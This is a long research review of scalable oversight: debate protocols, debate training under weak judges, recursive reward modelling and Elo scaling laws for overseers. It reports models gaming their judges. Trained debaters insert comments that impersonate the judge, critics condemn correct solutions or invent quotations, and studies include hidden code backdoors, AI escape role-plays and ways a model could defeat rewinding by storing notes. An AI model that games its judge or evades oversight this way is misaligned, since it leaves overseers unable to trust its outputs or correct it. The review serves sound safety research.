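If Bob only has to calculate and choose at random, Alice may not need an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design proofs in which one AI model convinces a weak checker. They worry that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of which is truthful.

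Debate protocols that limit dependence on single subclaims can't cover every task. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient proof system of this kind works for all computations that consult a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being correct, the checker has to examine every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes the result.

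Suppose a computation uses 10,000 human judgements and is robust to errors in 1% of them. A false result then requires more than 100 wrong judgements. If the checker examines 200 judgements at random, there is about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. The chance would be about the same with a million judgements.

Alice might try to invent her answers after learning which ones the checker will examine. To prevent this, she must first send a short cryptographic fingerprint of the complete list. She then proves that she has a list with that fingerprint and that it leads to her result, and reveals the entries the checker asks for. To change an entry, she would need to find two lists with the same fingerprint, which should be infeasible. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an Alice with unlimited computing power, but the checker must do much more work.

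They argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes anyway, and suggest achieving it by asking several people the same question. Voting protects against occasional human mistakes, but the conclusion still depends on every answer being correct. For example, if a conclusion needs 100 correct judgements, one wrong judgement can make it false. If nine people vote on each judgement, five wrong votes out of 900 can have the same effect, and these are harder to find by random checks.

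ε-robustness also makes no use of differences between subclaims. In the example of 99 studies, a random check finds one of 17 false answers 17% of the time. Bob finds one 26% of the time because he ignores the 33 studies that Alice already says don't support her. The difference grows with depth. Over five levels, checking the small claims evenly could take about 6,700 tries on average to find an error. More importantly, Alice would have to work out all 9.5 billion answers in advance, instead of only those along the path of each debate.

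*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a method that relies on developers' control of the model. The developers save the model's state once it has worked out its answers, ask about one, then restore the saved state before asking about another. No answer can then depend on the other questions, much as in cross-examination. This protects even against a model with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere the developers don't reset.

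Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker typically needed to check only about 76 of those answers to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. Checking 76 answers is enough only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to produce a false result. If 1% were enough, the same confidence would take about 2,800 checks. The experiment shows that the method works on computations that are very robust to wrong answers, but it doesn't show that real oversight tasks are as robust.

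*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) removes the need for robustness by having whoever answers a question attach a digital signature that Alice can't forge. The checker can then verify a long computation without repeating its questions. But when the questions call for human judgement, people have to answer and sign every one, whereas the other protocols let Alice predict most of their answers.

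All these single-prover methods need a description of the computation before the proof begins, so someone must already know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, even if carrying out the work would take too long. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task that people don't know how to do. Debate requires less in advance because Alice can devise her argument as she goes, but people still have to recognise whether each split is valid.

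## Training debaters against each other under a weaker judge

The guarantees for debate describe an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Training adjusts each debater a little at a time in response to the other's current strategy, and this process can circle a good equilibrium without reaching it. Even if training settles, it rewards honesty only if the judge is right often enough.

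### Why two learners can go round in circles

Some games have a potential function, a number that rises whenever a player improves their own payoff by changing strategy. If there are finitely many strategies, such changes must eventually stop. Zero-sum games generally have no such function.

Suppose Alice has to hide an error in one of two studies, and Bob has time to check only one. Bob wins a point from Alice if he checks the study with the error and loses a point to her otherwise. If both choose the first study, Alice gains by moving the error to the second. Bob then gains by checking the second, Alice by moving the error back, and Bob by checking the first again. Each change helped the player who made it, but both players are back where they started, so no score based only on their current choices can have risen with every change.

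Game theorists call this game matching pennies. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) splits any game into a potential part, a harmonic part, and a part that doesn't affect anyone's choices. The harmonic part produces cycles like this one and is absent from games with a potential function. Matching pennies has no potential part.

At equilibrium, each player chooses each study half the time. Let u be the probability that Alice chooses the first study minus the probability that she chooses the second, and let v be the same quantity for Bob. Bob's average gain is uv. If each player takes a small step of size η in the direction that improves their own payoff, then

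u(t+1) = u(t) − ηv(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + ηu(t).

The equilibrium is at u = v = 0. Squaring and adding gives the squared distance from it:

u(t+1)² + v(t+1)² = (1 + η²)·(u(t)² + v(t)²).

This is the earlier recurrence with a = 1 + η² and b = 0, so every step takes the players further from equilibrium. Suppose η = 0.1, and Alice starts by choosing the first study 80% of the time and Bob 50%. After 63 steps they have gone once around the equilibrium, and Alice chooses the first study 91% of the time. But averaged over those steps, Alice chose it 50% of the time and Bob 48%, which is close to equilibrium.

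Smaller steps slow the drift. In the limit of continuous learning, the distance from equilibrium stays constant and the players circle forever. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove this for a broad family of learning rules, in which each player favours whatever would have worked best so far but is penalised for extreme choices. They define a function G, closely related to a distance from equilibrium, and show that it stays constant if some equilibrium uses every action. From this they prove that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

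The result is more encouraging when some actions appear in no equilibrium. G then falls as the players abandon those actions, and any cycling continues only among the rest. So if no equilibrium of a debate includes a false answer, the debaters should stop giving false answers even if Bob's tactics keep changing. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume a fixed list of actions and learners that track how well every action would have done. A neural network can forget skills it no longer uses, as Irving and colleagues feared. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the cycling results to a large class of games with more irregular payoffs.

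### Learning rules that settle

The average in the example stayed near equilibrium because, in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium if both players' average regret (their shortfall against the best fixed choice) falls to zero. To use this average, developers would have to save every version of a debater and pick one at random for each question, but they normally use the last version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) acknowledges this gap in its own guarantee for language models.

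Other learning rules bring the latest strategies to equilibrium. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, find the best direction from there, then go back and step in that direction. In matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴ per step, or about 0.99 when η = 0.1, so the distance works as a progress measure. After 63 steps, Alice chooses the first study 72% of the time instead of 91%.

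In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) have each player play the running average of their strategies. Payoffs in these games are linear, so players can work out from successive averages what feedback the underlying strategies would have received. The gap from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps if players see how every action would have done, but the guarantee weakens to about 1/T^(1/5) if they see only the payoff for the action they took. Halving the gap then takes 32 times as many steps instead of twice as many. A debater trained on verdicts is closer to the second case, because it learns only how its own arguments did. In debate, payoffs are linear only in the probabilities of whole arguments, so averaging two networks' weights wouldn't have the same effect as averaging their behaviour.

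Debate is also difficult because nobody can list every possible argument. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, assume that each player can consult an oracle that finds the best reply to the opponent's play so far. With N possible replies, an efficient learner that uses exact best replies can have regret on the order of √N. Adding random noise before choosing reduces total regret over T steps to the order of √(T ln N), partly because the opponent can no longer predict the reply. For replies of 1,000 bits, √N is about 10¹⁵⁰, but ln N is 693. Ignoring constants, average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 steps. This guarantee again covers average play, and a real model may not find the best reply.

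Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. The judge picked the right answer more often when the debaters varied their wording at random and saw slightly altered versions of the judge's scores (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, since the test was one-tailed and they tried three kinds of noise. They didn't train any models, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training converges.

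### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a more direct test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward, to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at the start, but that model soon overtook it.

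In the debate version, Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour her, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. A single network plays both roles and learns from both. Alice and Bob can reason privately before they write, but the judge sees only the solution and the critique.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which the judge read Alice's solution without a critique, and with training on the true answers. Training on the true answers gave an approximate ceiling on performance. The other two versions used the true answers only to measure results.

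| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

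They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. Without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell while Alice's reward kept rising. In practice, developers wouldn't have the true answers, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

### The judge's correlation with the truth

The main measure of judge hacking was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Then

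MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right. If the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC is 0.63. If Alice learns to write more persuasively, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. Her average reward then rises from 75% to 96%, but the MCC falls to 0.20.

Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

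The judge's weaknesses may also be easier to learn than mathematics. The gap between Alice's reward on training problems and on validation problems was smaller when her reward came from the judge than when it came from the true answers, and this difference was larger in runs with a fifth of the data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick can fool the judge on many problems, while each mathematical skill applies to fewer. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

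Kenton and colleagues also checked for cycles by matching each saved version of Alice against versions of Bob from up to 5% of the training run earlier or later. A stable win rate would not have ruled out cycles, because two debaters can keep changing strategy while their win rate stays the same. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles. A large, slow cycle would probably have shown up as continued improvement against recent opponents, but the test could miss cycles much shorter than 5% of the run.

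### Word limits and extra turns

The debate runs limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In earlier experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. According to the paper, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a short limit can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

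Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. One of his prompts told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely conceded. He sometimes found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also sometimes complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. On this view, an aggressive critic is useful as long as his attacks make her answers more accurate.

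Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC declined most with Alice alone, less with a critique and least when Alice could also reply. With her reply, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with a single critique, and its MCC started lower but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. However, the debates were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations.

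The extra turn gave no advantage with the standard judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) also found no benefit from rebuttals, using untrained debaters and a critic that could choose to agree with the solution. These results are consistent if a reply helps mainly by correcting a critic that has learned to mislead a weak judge.

Whether Bob needs training is less clear. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that a fixed critic provided nearly all the benefit. It simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that scored best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy, but selecting the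 strongest critiques made almost no difference beyond that. Adding a reply to the critique improved results on coding problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

Arcadia Alignment selected from at most about 20 solutions at a time, which may be too little pressure for Alice to learn to beat a fixed critic. A long training run gives Alice many more chances to learn this. The experiment also used only 28 questions, so it could have missed small benefits from a stronger critic.

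### When accuracy rises but verdicts get worse

The earlier *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports more accurate verdicts after training debaters on reading-comprehension questions. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a debater's own answers more accurate.

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the first debater choose an answer to a mathematics problem, as Kenton and colleagues did. The debater's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to hack the judge by condemning solutions in harsh language whether or not they were right. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and attack it in its second.

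Alice's accuracy can rise even as the judge's verdicts get worse, because her incentive to be right requires only that she earn more for right solutions than for wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of her right solutions and 50% of her wrong ones. After Bob becomes harsher, it accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If 70% of her solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 78% to about 43%. Alice still has a reason to solve the problem, because a right solution is 15 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one. That gap was 40 points before, and it could disappear if Bob becomes persuasive enough.

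Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments mainly to the tasks. The model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of its problems and recognise most mistakes, so the researchers restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind model still had a lot of mathematics to learn, so finding better solutions may have earned it more reward than becoming more persuasive. The limits on critique length may also explain part of the difference, since DeepMind's critic hacked the judge without them.

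Kenton and colleagues also tried prompting Alice to give wrong answers. The model's accuracy started much lower but rose to roughly its usual peak, because right answers earned more reward. This is a mild test of misalignment, since an instruction is easier to override than a goal a model has learned. Debate also relies on both players trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

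Another experiment suggests that the judge is a bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with access to the true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He can therefore classify a solution as wrong and still have difficulty persuading the judge.

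### How well people and models judge debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge debates about little-known developments in science and technology, across five versions of the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as thinking that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

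In the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). For comparison, when participants questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the two statements, accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the judges were still wrong about two times in five. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate with others, accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the 28% of judgments with the highest confidence.

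Debate made some model judges more accurate and others less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues told the judges to hold a false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A judge's performance in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of how another model, or the same model with different beliefs, will respond to a debate.

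The debaters in this experiment were not trained to fool their judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater uses manipulative rhetoric. They generated debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used early framing, logical fallacies, professional jargon or extra length to influence the judge.

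Among 369 human judges, these tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect was in the same direction for every tactic, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Only 30% of the judges identified which side was using manipulative tactics. Speaking order had a larger effect than the tactics did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

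Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so a randomly chosen tactic might have a smaller effect. But training would select tactics in a similar way, on a far larger scale, by rewarding whatever persuades the judge. An 8.6-point shift towards the wrong side would reduce accuracy from 57.6% to 49%. This is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different questions, but it suggests that a little manipulation might remove the reward for honesty. If both debaters use the same tactics, the effects may partly cancel out.

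One possible remedy is to direct judges' attention to physical evidence. Judges who mentioned it in their explanations were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But judges who reason better may simply be more likely to mention evidence, so the researchers would need to test whether directing attention to it improves verdicts.

### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues tested the proposal by combining the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

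Juries of language models didn't gain significantly from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. One would expect this if copies of a model share most of their errors. Discussion also created pressure to conform. In three-member juries made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time.

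Juries made up of different models reversed this pattern. In mixed juries of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. But accuracy had been 61.3% before the debate, so half of this gain only recovered the accuracy lost during the debate.

### From one generation to the next

Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation. The DeepMind experiment tested one such step. A judge that solved 66.7% of the problems helped train a model that solved 74.7%, so a trained model can surpass its overseer. Whether each new model will keep surpassing its overseer depends on how strongly the overseer's errors affect the model it helps train.

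The results allow a very rough estimate of where the error would settle over repeated generations. The judge was wrong on 33.3% of the problems and the debate-trained model on 25.3%. A model trained with the true answers, equivalent to an error-free overseer, was wrong on 22.7%. In the recurrence e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b, this gives b = 22.7% and a = 0.08. If these values stayed the same, the error would settle at about 24.6% within a few generations. Most of that error would come from the limits of the model and training, and little from the judge.

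That is encouraging, but a and b would probably change. Developers would give each generation harder problems, where its overseer makes more mistakes, and a more capable model may find new ways to exploit those mistakes. The estimate also uses the judge's skill at solving problems as a proxy for its skill at judging solutions, but a model may improve at one without improving at the other.

Judging skill is a particular concern because Alice and Bob share one network, so a model that becomes the next judge has also practised persuading a judge to reject correct solutions. Deploying only Alice's first answer hides this behaviour from users, but training the next generation could bring it back. Kenton and colleagues didn't test their trained model as a judge. Separate networks for Alice and Bob would avoid the problem but use twice as much memory.

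The experiments also leave out the recursive part of debate, since their judges read whole solutions or arguments instead of settling one small claim. A person who is right 57.6% of the time about an unfamiliar technology might be far more reliable about a single calculation. But a debater that can fool a judge with a 100-word critique might also learn to choose misleading subclaims.

To test repeated generations, researchers could use the trained model to judge a larger one on harder problems with known answers, then repeat the process. They could measure each new judge's MCC at the start of training and how quickly it falls. If the MCC starts lower or falls faster for later judges, the chain may fail even though its first step raised accuracy.

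## Recursive reward modelling and chains of overseers

Recursive reward modelling builds a chain of overseers, in which each trained agent helps people evaluate the next. Leike and colleagues describe it as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. In one of their examples, people want to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so they divide the evaluation among other agents, which summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. The writing itself is not divided. Most educated people could do any of these evaluation jobs, so people can train the helpers directly.

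### The inductive assumption

The chain starts with an agent whose work people can judge without help. Each later step relies on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, so that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. With a reliable helper, people must also judge the harder task about as accurately as they judged the easier one, and the reward model must learn their judgements accurately enough.

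The first assumption can fail even for simple outputs. Checking a bare "yes" or "no" may be as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well, because explanations are usually easier to check than to write. Obfuscated arguments are an exception, since nobody can find the flaw in the explanation.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of circular dependence between evaluation tasks. Judging a plan to solve climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about climate change. A chain of helpers for this task might never reach a question that people can judge without help.

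### What would count as progress

An inductive proof would need two progress measures. Task difficulty must fall at every step from an agent down to its helpers, which rules out circles like the one above. The error rate of assisted evaluation must also stay acceptably low at every step up the chain.

Suppose a user scores a novel with the help of five reports. Each report is wrong with probability e, and the user overlooks a share m of the wrong ones. If every overlooked mistake spoils the score, and the user adds another 2% of errors, the scores are wrong about 5m·e + 2% of the time. Suppose also that the agent trained on these scores is wrong as often as the scores are when it becomes a helper. The error rate then follows the earlier recurrence with a = 5m and b = 2%. If users overlook 10% of mistakes, the error rate settles at 4%. If they overlook 30%, each step multiplies the inherited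 error rate by 1.5.

Leike and colleagues suggest damping mistakes by using several agents at once or training agents to look for errors. Both would lower m, but neither Leike and colleagues nor the later experiments prove that either would keep a below 1. In addition, judge hacking may raise m during training.

### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book, usually after three more layers. People compared the model's summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Together, this took over 50 times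 as long as one of the smaller tasks.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from layer to layer. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The wider chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. People judged each summary only against the text the model was given to summarise, so anyone comparing higher-level summaries would have taken the proposal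 as fact. The average score per step was therefore a poor measure of progress on the whole book. Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original text, but the models could not read enough text at once to do the same.

Extra training on passages generally seemed to improve summaries one layer up, though the researchers didn't measure this systematically. Training on the higher layers was less successful. A model trained on only the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on every layer. The last model trained on every layer was noticeably worse than the one before it.

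Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this decline and didn't rule out a bug. But they found that people agreed with one another less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Errors from lower layers can therefore cause the model to make further errors and also make the human feedback less reliable.

### Critiques written by models

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model could help people find flaws in short summaries. Some people worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

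Extra critiques are useful only if they are right, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a known flaw. Other people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. For this one step, help made people better at finding flaws with little loss of accuracy, but even with it they missed more than half of the intended flaws.

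Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. This is encouraging for a chain, because the critic has to keep up with the agent it evaluates. However, a model may recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues generated pairs of answers and chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer had flaws or its critiques, as rated by people. Critiques picked better answers on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the model's estimate picked better answers and the difference didn't shrink in larger models, so on some tasks the user receives only part of what the helper has learned.

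### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing an answer. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 per subject. At the first level, a person read two other people's answers and reasoning before choosing an answer. At the second, the person also read two critiques of those answers, and the third level added two critiques of those critiques.

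| Stage | English reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| Critique | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Critique of critiques | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Third-level critique | 67.2% | 93.8% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and people generally took no longer. But people at higher levels could also draw on more of other people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among ordinary critiques that required about the same total effort. Critiques of critiques beat the vote by 4.0 percentage points in mathematics and by 0 to 2.6 points in the other four subjects. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the second level's advantage was at most about three questions in any subject.

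In the next experiment, language models wrote the answers and critiques, and people made the final judgement. The people did better than the model outputs they reviewed in 10 of 12 comparisons, sometimes by only one question. But in three of the four cases, a third level of critique made them less accurate than a second did. On the larger model's mathematics answers, for example, their accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.3% with the second level, then fell to 65.6% with the third.

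Models had more difficulty when they did all the critiquing themselves. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, gave the right answer 55.5% of the time when shown one right and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% when both were wrong. Gemma 2 9B recovered from two wrong inputs 13.6% of the time at the first level, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. A mistake that two critics share is therefore close to a fixed point, and adding levels made it harder to correct. Stronger models might recover more often.

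### Training critics and helping raters

Later work trains critics by reinforcement learning, which requires choosing what to reward. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that when a critic's reward depended only on whether another model's answer was correct, its critiques became more helpful. But its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones lagged behind, and training could collapse. A two-stage method that trains both skills avoided these problems.

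Rewarding critiques directly can also go wrong. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it began repeating identical critiques, so the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final judgements fell. *EnGRICH* (2026) adds a second critic, which learns from human critiques what points a good critique should cover and then checks whether each is present and correct. This adds one level to the chain of overseers.

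*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weak model to advise a stronger one. The method accepts a critique only if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. This keeps many bad critiques out of training, but it requires known correct answers, which won't exist for the tasks that most need a chain of overseers.

People may also gain little from an assistant that is better than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studies this case with an AI rater that is more accurate overall than a typical human rater. It uses the AI's confidence to select cases for people to judge, and tests ten forms of assistance on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. If they did, m in the novel example would be 100%, and five helpers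 would multiply small errors by five at every step.

### Elo ratings for overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as models become more capable. They treat it as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to evade it. Each model gets one Elo rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the opponent. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

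p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

so a 400-point lead wins ten games out of 11.

The researchers then compare these ratings with general ability, for which they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once the model plays as well as possible. If g is general ability, the rising part is

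E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁), for g between g₁ and g₂.

The rating stays at E₁ below g₁ and at its maximum above g₂. In a test of this pattern on a simple counting game, models wrote programs to play, and ratings stopped rising once the programs found the winning strategy.

The table shows the four oversight games and the estimated success rate for an opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

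| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, opponents barely do | 9.4% |

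The high figure for debate is less impressive because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker opponents. The rising line for opponents therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at deception.

The success rates are also extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines, assuming that skill never levels off. They tested individual games but never ran a chain in which one model's success made it the next overseer.

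### A chain worked through

Engels and colleagues model a chain in which a trusted overseer supervises a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next one. The chain fails if any step fails.

Suppose the final model is D points above the first overseer in general ability, and the chain covers this gap in n equal steps. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead over an opponent of equal general ability. At each step the opponent is D/n points more capable, so the overseer's lead is A − D/n, and the chain succeeds with probability

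P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.03% |

With a 400-point advantage, a single step uses up the overseer's lead and leaves an even contest. With two steps, the overseer leads by 200 points in each, so each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but the extra chance to fail makes the whole chain less likely to succeed than with two. With no advantage, the overseer is always the weaker player, and Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best. They also find that the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, as the advantage grows very large.

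A constant advantage does not keep a long chain reliable. If D is 2,000 and A is still 400, the best choice is ten steps, and all ten succeed only 6.4% of the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the chance of success by about 0.58, even with the best choice of steps.

The overseer's lead could serve as a progress measure, but it would have to grow along the chain. If each step has a 10% chance of failure, the chain succeeds 35% of the time after ten steps and 12% after 20. If the first step has a 10% chance of failure and each later step halves that risk, the chain succeeds at least 81% of the time, however long it is. To halve the risk, the lead must grow by about 120 points per step. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers improved faster than opponents, so their lead would grow along the chain. It would stop growing if the overseers' performance levelled off.

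Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers have to run such a chain repeatedly. If each run has a 5% chance of permanent loss of control, the cumulative chance exceeds 50% after 14 runs.

### Whether the steps fail independently

The formula multiplies success rates measured in separate games. This is valid only if earlier successes don't change a step's chance of succeeding. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another in ways that worsen or lessen errors.

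Shared causes of failure weaken a vote, but they can help a chain because a chain succeeds only if every step does. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time, the chain succeeds 58% of the time when they fail independently and 76% of the time when they always fail together.

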